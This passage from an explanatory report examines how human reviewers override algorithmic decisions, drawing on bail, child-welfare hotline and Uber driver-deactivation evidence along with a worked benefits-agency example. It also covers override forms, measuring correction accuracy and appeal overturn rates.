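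Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, since they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this account but do not prove it, since some judges may simply have accepted that the legislature wanted more people released. The estimate probably also includes any effect of the new law's requirement that judges give a reason for disagreeing. On these figures, judges still demanded money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it, so a high override rate does not rule out a strong influence from the recommendation.

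McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show how this pull wastes private information. In their model, a decision-maker suffers an extra personal loss when she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Applied to a reviewer considering a recommended refusal, she should grant the benefit if the chance that the applicant does not qualify is no more than

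*R / (R + G)*

where *R* is the harm of a wrongful refusal and *G* is the harm of a wrongful grant. If a wrongful grant against the software's advice also costs her *D* in criticism or a bad appraisal, she will grant it only if that chance is no more than

*R / (R + G + D)*

If *R*, *G* and *D* are all equal, the limit falls from one half to one third. Suppose Ben's explanation leaves the reviewer 60% sure that he qualifies. The 40% chance that he does not is below one half, so she ought to pay him, but it is above one third, so her own interests favour letting the refusal stand. She would need to be at least 67% sure before she overrode it.

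McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending an option less often when it is riskier for the reviewer to reject, and giving no recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. The agency could send borderline refusals to reviewers with the facts and no proposed outcome. This removes the personal risk of disagreeing, but also any useful information the recommendation would have given the reviewer. The agency can reduce *D* directly by treating a wrongful refusal that a reviewer approved as seriously as a wrongful grant she made on her own judgement. Training her to spot software errors would not reduce *D*.

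### What the reviewer sees and has to write

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output is the best-studied remedy for automation bias. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which deciding first reduced overreliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that did not require it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that users tend to find the most effective of these interventions frustrating or cumbersome. Such interventions can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three interventions meant to interrupt automatic acceptance did not reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking.

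Deciding first also takes longer. If a full independent decision takes 30 minutes and checking the software's decision takes 20, staff who could do 5,000 reviews will complete about 3,300. But the agency gets a record of what each reviewer thought before and after seeing the output. Often switching to the software's answer without citing a new fact suggests automation bias or fear of blame. The EDPS recommends this method for non-urgent decisions.

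Showing reviewers the software's reasons can make their decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

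This suggests showing the reviewer facts she can verify quickly. "Refused because income of £1,800 exceeds £1,500" is easy to understand but gives her no reason to doubt it. "The only payment from this employer in 12 months", with a link to the bank statement, gives her something to check in a few seconds. Guo and Spiess's method for highlighting surprising facts could help choose what to show, though she may stop looking once she has read the highlighted facts.

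Many systems require a reason only when the reviewer disagrees. Privacy International, a campaign group, says officials using a Home Office tool that recommends immigration cases for action have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, that staff can accept or reject recommendations and that it sets no targets for either. The choices are still unequal if only rejection requires extra work. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording a reason. The group has filed a complaint that, according to Computer Weekly, calls such features "design nudges".

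Beck and colleagues tested how extra work affects disagreement by asking some participants only to mark a figure as wrong and others also to enter the correct one. Those who had to enter it missed more errors but also changed fewer figures that had been right. Their accuracy was 68% against 66% in the simple comparison, and no different in the regression. A small burden on overrides may therefore discourage bad ones as well as good ones. Four of the seven figures were wrong in the part of the experiment that counted, whereas only one in ten of the agency's refusals is wrong, so a careless reviewer at the agency could spoil many more correct decisions. But each good override the burden prevents leaves someone like Ben without money.

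If reviewers must give a reason when they agree as well as when they override, agreeing no longer takes less effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with auditing a sample of agreements to detect rubber-stamping. Reviewers who agree with most outputs may still soon start pasting in the same reason each time. An agency could test whether the requirement leads to more corrected errors or only to longer reviews by repeating the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026) with its own staff. In that experiment, 129 students reviewed AI suggestions about their writing. One group had to write a short reason each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion, and the other only had to choose.

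### Recording a reason someone can use

Hospitals have been asking people for years why they override software, and some of the results are discouraging. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million drug alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. The system was supposed to require a reason from a menu, but 37.7% of the overrides are recorded as having no reason selected. Another 43.3% are recorded as "physician approved override", which adds no information beyond the override itself. Staff typed their own text for only 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

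The doctors may have had good reasons, and pharmacists judged most of a small sample of the overrides appropriate. But there were more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient, too many for anyone to explain each override properly. The menu was also badly designed, because most of its options, such as "physician clinical judgement" or "consulted physician, OK received", recorded who had approved or reviewed the order but not what that person knew.

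About 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. Alsaidan and colleagues explain that a doctor could set off several of these by combining tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. An option reading "different strengths making up one dose" would have recorded this in one click. One of the few useful free-text entries recorded that a patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times, so staff had given out all the prescriptions that day. The system lacked this information about refills, and the same problem probably affected other patients.

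The agency's form could ask for the same kind of information:

| Question | Possible answers | Ben's case |
|---|---|---|
| What did you decide? | Agree, change or refer | Change to a grant |
| Which fact decided it? | One sentence, or "no new fact" | The £1,800 was a single payment from a former employer who had underpaid him |
| How do you know? | Document, other record, phone call or visit, with the date | Employer's letter of 3 March |
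| What was wrong with the system's information? | Missing, misread, out of date, different meaning here, or don't know | Misread |
| Could other cases share this? | No, don't know, or yes (say which) | Yes: people paid arrears after leaving a job |

A reviewer who agrees with the software answers only the first three questions and names the fact she checked. The software should attach the case number automatically, so nobody has to guess whose record was wrong, as happened with the Home Office's border system.

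The "no new fact" option matters because some reviewers will override on a hunch or because they think the rule is unfair. If the form forces them to name a fact, they may invent one, and whoever reads the forms later will look for an error that does not exist. "Don't know" is an acceptable answer to the last question, since a reviewer who sees one file at a time may not know how many others are like it.

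To build the menus, the agency should run a trial in which reviewers explain a few hundred overrides in their own words, then include the facts that come up most often. If reviewers override 500 of their 5,000 cases a year and spend three minutes on each full form, the forms will take 25 hours. Thirty seconds for each of the 4,500 agreements adds about 38 hours. At 20 minutes a case, the reviews themselves take nearly 1,700 hours, so the agency has time to ask for reasons whether reviewers override or agree.

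## Testing whether overrides improve decisions

The agency's override forms record what its reviewers changed and the reasons they gave, but not whether the changes were right. A reviewer who pays Ben corrects an error, but she creates one if she also pays Alice, who really does earn £1,800 every month. The agency has to count both the errors its reviewers correct and the errors they create before it can say that they improve on the software.

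### Corrections and new errors

Call the share of the software's decisions that are wrong *e*. Reviewers override some share *h* of the wrong decisions and some share *f* of the correct ones. If there are only two possible outcomes, overriding a wrong decision always puts it right, and overriding a correct one always makes it wrong. When both mistakes do equal harm, overrides help only if

*h × e > f × (1 − e)*

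Suppose the agency could review all 20,000 refusals, of which 10% are wrong. If reviewers override 60% of the 2,000 wrongful refusals, they correct 1,200 errors. If they also override 5% of the 18,000 correct refusals, they create 900 new errors. The number of wrong decisions falls from 2,000 to 1,700.

That is a small gain for reviewers who are twelve times as likely to override a wrong refusal as a correct one. Correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a small share of them is a lot of people. Rearranging the condition gives the ratio that reviewers have to beat:

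*h / f > (1 − e) / e*

The ratio has to exceed 9 for refusals and about 32 across all the agency's decisions, where *e* is 3%. If the same reviewers looked at all 100,000 decisions and behaved the same way, they would correct 1,800 errors and create 4,850. The agency would make about twice as many wrong decisions as the software alone. Meehl's warning about seeing too many broken legs therefore matters most when the software makes few errors.

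The two mistakes rarely do equal harm. With *R* and *G* again standing for the harm of a wrongful refusal and of a wrongful grant, overriding refusals helps when

*h / f > (1 − e) / e × G / R*

If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the ratio for refusals has to exceed only 3. The same difference in harm raises the threshold for grants, because overriding a correct grant produces a wrongful refusal. Only one grant in 80 is wrong, so the ratio would have to exceed 79 even if the harms were equal. With the threefold difference, it would have to exceed 237, so a reviewer would need something close to proof to justify stopping a payment.

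Overrides can also reduce errors without being worth the cost of the reviews. If each wrong decision causes £1,000 of harm, preventing 300 errors avoids £300,000 of harm, but 20,000 reviews at £30 each cost £600,000. The earlier calculation favoured reviewing an average refusal because it assumed that reviewers get 5% of cases wrong. These reviewers leave 8.5% wrong, and the agency would have to measure its own reviewers' error rate to know which figure is closer.

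Overrides may produce a net gain even if one group of them does harm. Suppose reviewers named a new fact in 1,100 of their 2,100 overrides and were right in 990 of those. In the other 1,000 they ticked "no new fact" and were right in only 210. If the agency stopped accepting overrides without a new fact, reviewers would correct 990 errors and create 110. The net gain would rise from 300 to 880, provided that reviewers did not start inventing facts.

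### The same override rate, three different results

These reviewers override 10.5% of refusals, close to the 10% that are wrong. A manager might find this reassuring, but other teams could reach the same rate with very different results:

| Team | Errors corrected | Errors created | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts carefully | 1,800 | 300 | 10.5% | 500 |
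| The reviewers above | 1,200 | 900 | 10.5% | 1,700 |
| Overrides at random | 210 | 1,890 | 10.5% | 3,680 |

A very low override rate can show that errors are getting through, but no override rate can prove that overrides improve decisions. To establish that, the agency has to find out which decisions were right.

### Selective labels

If a reviewer overrides a refusal and the agency pays the applicant, later wage records may show whether he qualified. If she lets the refusal stand, usually nobody looks at it again. The agency can therefore learn that 1,200 of its 2,100 overrides were right, but not that 800 of the 17,900 refusals it let stand were wrong. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the decision determines whether anyone sees the true outcome. The same problem arises in courts, where a judge can find out whether a defendant she released came back for trial,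 but nobody can observe whether one she jailed would have.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, explains why people in jail might not have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded data. The judge may have detained them because of something outside the data. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and a judge detains 20 of them because the police reports describe threats. Of the 80 she releases, eight (10%) miss court or face a new arrest. If eight of the 20 in jail would have done the same, the true rate for the whole group is 16%. Anyone who applies the 10% to all 100 will underestimate the danger of releasing everyone and think the judge's detentions were pointless.

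The agency can investigate a random sample of the refusals that reviewers upheld, phoning each applicant and checking payroll records. A court has no equivalent option, because it could not ethically release defendants at random to see what they do. A sample of 500 upheld refusals should turn up about 22 wrongful ones. Allowing for chance, the agency could then estimate that between 500 and 1,100 wrongful refusals remain in total, and that its reviewers catch between 50% and 70% of the errors. It should investigate a sample of the overrides in the same way, since a claimant who never qualified may go on receiving money without anyone noticing.

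A *blind second review* is quicker. Another reviewer decides the case without seeing the software's or the first reviewer's decision, and the agency mixes overridden cases with others so that she can't guess which ones were overridden. But this only measures agreement, and both reviewers can be wrong. If the letter from Ben's former employer is missing from the file, both may refuse him. And if the first reviewer learned about the payment by phone, the second reviewer's decision will make a good override look like a mistake unless she can see a note of the call. She should see every fact the first reviewer found, but not the first reviewer's decision.

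Researchers who study courts usually rely on *quasi-random assignment*. When a rota determines which judge hears a case, every judge on the same shifts should get a similar mix of defendants. Researchers can then use lenient judges' cases to learn what happens to the sort of people whom strict judges detain. Suppose 12% of released defendants get into trouble under judges who release 80% of them, and 13% under judges who release 90%. Extending that trend suggests a figure of about 14% if judges released everyone. This assumes that the trend continues, which is fairly safe where some judges already release almost everybody. The agency can allow the same comparison by assigning refusals to reviewers at random. Otherwise, a reviewer who specialises in self-employed applicants may look worse than her colleagues only because her cases are harder.

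### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court appearance or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges made 37,855 decisions. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

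A judge who disagrees with the tool may rank the defendants in the same order of risk but prefer to release more or fewer of them, or she may think the order is wrong. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. For each of a range of scores, they took the defendants below that score, plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those she released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

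On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. In the working paper, they also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

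The judges' detentions seem to have achieved little. Among the 83% of defendants who were released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If all defendants had been released, the rate would have been an estimated 14.7%. Releasing everyone would probably still have led to more incidents in total, about 14.7 per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would have been out of jail. The gap between 15.9% and 14.7% is also not much larger than the standard error. But if the judges had been good at choosing whom to detain, the people they released should have been clearly safer than average.

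### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues compared good and bad judges by dividing them according to how likely each was to be worse than the algorithm. The better group contains every judge for whom that probability was below 90%, so the groups do not exactly match the 10% and the 90%. The better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, and the other group's was 3.5 percentage points higher.

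The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Years of experience, political affiliation, gender, race and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Only a career in law enforcement did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Angelova and colleagues then built a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. Such an imitation reproduces a judge's habits, such as being harsh on people already on probation, but leaves out whatever else influenced her that day. The imitations of the two groups did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges outperformed their imitation, while the others did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in how they used private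 information.

Some of that information was in the report that judges received on each defendant. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or whose report listed an aggravating factor such as a threat to others, although these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges said they considered mental health, drug use and money, and they more often released people on condition of treatment or supervision.

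The worse judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed after such cases.

These explanations are more tentative than the main result because they come from comparisons within a group of 62 judges. Still, the differences in performance seem stable. A judge who did badly in the first half of her cases tended to do badly in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to pick out the good ones, and the agency would have the same difficulty with its reviewers. If ten reviewers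 each made 50 overrides in a year, one whose overrides were right 57% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 43% to 71% that year.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to human judgement. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be taken into care or that someone will report the family again. If the score for being taken into care was 18 or above, the tool flagged the report, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

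For more than two years, until February 2019, a fault caused the tool to read some entries in the county's databases as zero and display the wrong score for many families. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that the workers did not know about the fault but could look up the correct records themselves. The county later calculated the correct scores, so researchers could see how workers had responded to wrong ones without having to introduce errors themselves.

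*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers investigated 66% of the reports the tool flagged, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They compensated more for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received county services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

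Overrides can do more harm than good even when workers override wrong outputs more often than correct ones. The workers overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and about 34% of flags overall, a ratio of roughly 1.3. By the arithmetic above, overriding flags at these rates does more good than harm only if more than about 44% of the flags are wrong. This calculation underrates the workers' overrides because it assumes that every correctly calculated flag marked a family who needed an investigation. A family with a high score may have had a recent investigation that found nothing. The figures on services are better evidence, but they cover only the families whom the county investigated, and county staff themselves decide which families to offer services.

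The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, studied the data again in 2022 in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper with the same main title. They compared reports with similar true scores, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, and again found strong evidence that a score that was too low did not lead workers to ignore a family at risk. There were only 41 mistaken flags, too few for a firm conclusion, but workers seemed more likely to investigate these families than similar families without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This hints at automation bias. It does not contradict the earlier 57%, which compares mistaken flags with other flags, because workers can override mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still follow them too often.

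The fault was not random, which limits what both papers can show. It replaced existing entries with zeros, so it mostly affected families with a history in the county's records. Workers could see that history on another screen. The errors were also mostly small, with the displayed score off by more than five points in only 10% of cases. The studies therefore show that people can make up for data that a system has misread, as long as they can still see the data. They provide less evidence about facts that no database contains.

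De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the workers did well because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing long-serving workers with those who started later. The newer workers followed the scores more closely, but there was no evidence that they were worse at compensating for wrong ones.

### Whether overrides make decisions fairer

Fogliato and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had determined which reports were investigated, with the same share investigated overall. The estimated rates were 66% for reports involving Black children and 51% for the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points. This was smaller than the gap the tool alone would have produced, but the same as the gap when workers decided without the tool, before it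 was introduced.

The gap between poorer neighbourhoods and the rest narrowed more. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 65% of reports from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of other reports. Workers with the tool investigated 58% and 57%, compared with 66% and 61% before they had it.

A smaller gap does not prove that decisions were fairer to individual families, because nobody knows how many of the uninvestigated children needed help. The bail study comes closer to testing fairness because it estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and judges who were more accurate also tended to be fairer.

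Overrides have made disparities worse elsewhere. Cheng and Chouldechova cite an earlier paper by Albright, which found that the Kentucky judges overrode the law's recommendation of release without money bail more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. An agency should therefore break down its corrections and new errors by group, since a team can improve decisions on average while making them worse for some applicants.

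### How caseworkers explain away a score

Neither the judges nor the hotline workers had to explain aloud why they disagreed. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score. Those teams discussed each report and reached a view before looking at the score, the order the EDPS recommends for avoiding automation bias.

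Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. Both times, the team had meant to set a report aside but acted on it because the score was high. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." They accepted a score without question when it matched their own view, but when it didn't, they usually looked for a fault in the tool and kept their decision.

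Some of the caseworkers' reasons were sound. They decided against investigating several families with high scores because the parents were already seeing a social worker or a drug counsellor. In another case, they suspected that the score reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. The agency's form is meant to collect facts of this kind.

Other reasons were mistaken. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history on file was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records at all. A reviewer can therefore enter a specific, plausible reason on an override form and still be wrong about what data the tool used. The study cannot show how often such reasons led to bad decisions, because it did not follow what happened to the children.

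Eiermann and colleagues cite a separate analysis of the Douglas County trial that found that access to the scores made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but no more likely to dismiss low-risk ones. They also list other evaluations of such tools, including one by Grimon and Mills, and say that the effects on how often agencies intervene have been uneven. Comparing teams with and without a tool tests the tool and the overrides together, so a good result might come from workers following the scores, knowing when to ignore them, or both.

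### Why the results differ

The Allegheny workers had much better access to facts than the bail judges. The judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The Allegheny workers spent about half an hour on a call and could open the family's records. They were also correcting mistakes about facts they could check, such as whether a family had a history with the county, whereas the judges had to predict whether a defendant would turn up in court. On this evidence, a benefits reviewer should be better at establishing whether Ben's £1,800 was a one-off than at predicting whether he will find a job by summer.

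The error rate of the output matters as much as the skill of the reviewer. The pharmacists in Riyadh may have approved of most of the overrides they checked because most of the drug alerts were unnecessary. Suppose that 90 of every 100 alerts are needless and ten are warranted. Doctors who dismiss all 90 needless alerts and five of the warranted ones have an override rate of 95%, about the same as in Riyadh. About 95% of their overrides are appropriate, but they have missed half of the real dangers. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as obeying a needless alert, they would have done less harm by obeying every alert. So neither the override rate nor the share of overrides that experts approve of is enough to judge the overrides by.

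Incentives can push people towards leniency or towards intervention. Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient made Kentucky's judges more lenient, probably because it protected them from blame. Caseworkers have more to fear from ignoring a high score than from ignoring a low one. If a child comes to harm after they dismissed a score of 20, their careers may end, while an unnecessary visit to a family rarely gets anyone into trouble. This would explain why both changed decisions in Douglas County were to do more. It may also explain why the Allegheny workers, who needed a supervisor's permission to dismiss a flag, coped better with scores that were too low than with mistaken flags.

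People also need feedback to learn which of their hunches are reliable, and judges get very little. When a released defendant is arrested again, a different judge usually hears the new case, and a defendant kept in jail has no chance to prove the judge wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well compared with an algorithm. They think this was because participants learned after each prediction whether it was right. In studies without such feedback, people did considerably worse. The agency could give its reviewers some of this feedback by telling them what follow-up investigations found in their own cases.

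The quality of the algorithm also affects the comparison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on the first randomised trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. A later analysis of the trial found that the tool on its own would have made more mistakes than the judges, mainly by imposing unnecessary cash bail. Judges who overrode this tool were therefore rejecting worse advice than judges in the mid-Atlantic city received.

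Companies have also tested overrides, and they can measure success in money. In a field experiment described by Fogliato and colleagues, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants in the car industry who could override a data-driven tool. They concluded that companies should reconsider the value of giving managers this power, although the effect may depend on the type of decision. Other research cited by Fogliato and colleagues found that shop managers who changed automatic stock orders were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store, which the software ignored. A test that measured only how well the orders matched sales would have recorded some of those changes as mistakes.

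### When the reviewer has a different aim

The same objection applies to the study of bail judges. A judge who releases a man because he is the only carer for his children may know that he is a high risk. If he then misses court, the study counts her decision as a bad prediction, although she was not making a prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem, because the measure of success leaves out something the decision-maker values.

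Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly to avoid this problem, because the law in the city they studied allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They also repeated the analysis with other definitions of success, in case some judges had different goals, such as preventing only violent crime. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

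These checks make it unlikely that a preference for one type of offence or one group of defendants explains the result. They cannot rule out every private motive, such as sympathy for a particular family. A judge who acts on sympathy may be breaking the rules of her job, but training her to predict better will not change her decisions.

Research that makes fewer assumptions about judges' aims reaches a more cautious conclusion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) studied bail decisions in another dataset and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm was clearly better in the cases where they made such mistakes. Whether replacing them in every case would be better depended on the relative weight given to avoiding misconduct and keeping people out of jail. The 20% does not contradict the 90%,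 because it is a minimum and comes from a different set of judges.

The agency can reduce this uncertainty by writing down what counts as a correct decision before it starts measuring. If eligibility depends only on the income rule, a reviewer who pays Alice out of sympathy has made an error. If the rules also let reviewers pay people who would otherwise lose their homes, the same override might be correct, and the follow-up investigation would have to cover Alice's rent as well as her wages.

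## Reversing a decision after it has taken effect

The agency's reviewers can look at 5,000 decisions a year, so most refusals go out before anyone has read the file. Suppose Ben's is one of them. The software has counted his £1,800 as regular income, the agency has refused him, and his rent is due. He can still appeal. An appeal brings in the person who knows the missing fact, but a fault in any of its several steps can leave the refusal in place.

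### From the notice to the remedy

Ben first has to find out that the agency has made a decision and that software made it. If he believes an official read his file, he may assume she knew about the one-off payment and thought it irrelevant. He has a better idea of what was missed if he knows that software compared last month's deposits with a limit. Some people never learn this much, which may be why none of the travellers held because of wrong Helios records complained.

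The letter also has to give reasons specific enough to reveal the mistake. Ben would know what to dispute if he read "We treated the £1,800 you received last month as your regular monthly income", but not if he read only "Your income is too high". The agency could test a draft by showing it to people it has wrongly refused and asking whether they can find the error.

Next, Ben needs a way to submit the fact. A menu of standard grounds for appeal may not cover his case, because its author could easily have overlooked the same circumstances the software's designer did. A free-text box and a way to attach a document would be enough. The agency should ask only for evidence relevant to the disputed point, which in his case is one letter from a former employer.

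The reviewer then has to decide the case from scratch, taking that letter into account. If she only checks whether the software applied the income rule correctly to the recorded data, she will find that it did, and Ben will lose.

Ben and the agency both need deadlines. Ben may wait weeks for his former employer to write, so the agency should let him file the appeal first and send the evidence later. The agency should also have to reply within a set time, though even a short wait can be too long for the person appealing. When private insurers in the United States refused to pay for a stay in a nursing facility, older patients who appealed waited around six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that patients usually spend such waits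 in hospital, where extra days raise the risk of infections and falls.

Meanwhile, the agency should prevent whatever harm it can. If it is stopping an existing payment, it can keep paying until the appeal is over. A new applicant like Ben has no payment to continue, but the agency could offer him an advance, with a clear warning that he will have to repay it if he loses. These measures can fail even when the rules provide for them, for example if a separate debt-collection team isn't told about the appeal.

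A remedy has to undo the consequences as well as the decision. If Ben's payments only restart next month, he will still owe last month's rent, so he needs back payments and perhaps reimbursement for any late fees. His record also needs to be corrected, or the software may refuse him again at the next recalculation.

Courts can order a company to reverse some of a decision's effects. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an April 2021 order giving Uber one week to reopen the accounts of drivers it had dismissed. Reopening an account lets a driver earn again but does not replace the income lost while it was closed. The order is also weak evidence about how Uber made its decisions, because Uber had not taken part in the case. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports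 Uber's objection that the judgment was "automatic and not considered".

### The human review at Uber

Uber did take part in another case about closed accounts, where it argued that people had made the decisions. Its risk team used software to detect possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's March 2021 summary of the case, Uber closed an account only after two members of the team agreed. The Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021 that this was human involvement. Four drivers appealed.

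On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. Turner (2023), writing for the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes its finding that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. European data-protection law restricts such decisions when they seriously affect someone and entitles that person to information about the logic behind them.

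The case shows several of the faults above. Uber sent the drivers a message that it had closed their accounts for fraud, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling notes that nobody at Uber had any personal contact with them. The employees who reviewed the cases worked in Kraków. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that the messages to three of the four drivers did not specify what they had done wrong, and that Uber declared the closures final. A driver with an innocent explanation for a strange-looking trip did not know which trip to explain, and the reviewers decided without hearing from him.

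Requiring two employees to agree was a weak safeguard here. If both see the same software alert and trip data, and neither speaks to the driver, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. The court ruled on the drivers' right to the information they had requested about the decisions, and did not find that they were innocent of fraud.

The Court of Appeal also ruled that day against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. In 2021 the district court had ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. On appeal, the drivers sought more information, including the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that Ola kept on each of them.

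Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (the headline misdescribes the rulings) reports the companies' defence that disclosing information about fraud allegations would weaken their security and expose trade secrets. The security concern has some force because a driver who knows exactly what triggers an alert can avoid triggering it. The court rejected the defence, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) says that companies cannot use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining such decisions. Telling a driver which trips the company considered suspicious and why might resolve much of the conflict, because he could then answer the accusation without learning the full detection rule.

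The drivers did not get their explanation quickly after winning. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance. Eurofound says the order concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains that Uber's software closed accounts temporarily when it detected possible fraud and permanently when customers' ratings stayed too low, and says Uber has since stopped doing this. Uber disputes part of the finding, saying that suspensions over fraud were usually brief and that it never automated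 permanent closures (press report republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*). The fine may deter other companies, but it came at least four years after the events and does not repay the drivers' lost income.

### What an overturn rate measures

Even without these faults, the agency's appeals will correct few of its errors if most people do not appeal. Of the 20,000 people the agency refuses in a year, it refuses 2,000 wrongly and 18,000 rightly. Assume that 10% of those wrongly refused appeal, and 90% of those who appeal win. Assume also that 1% of those rightly refused appeal, and 10% of those who appeal win.

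| Applicants | Refused | Appeal | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 2,000 | 200 | 180 |
| Rightly refused | 18,000 | 180 | 18 |
| All | 20,000 | 380 | 198 |

The *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that the agency reverses, is 198 out of 380, or 52%. Only 10% of the agency's refusals are wrong, but a newspaper might misread the overturn rate and report that half are. Successful appeals correct only 180 of the year's 3,000 context errors, or 6%, and the other 18 create new errors. A manager who looked only at the overturn rate might think appeals corrected a much larger share.

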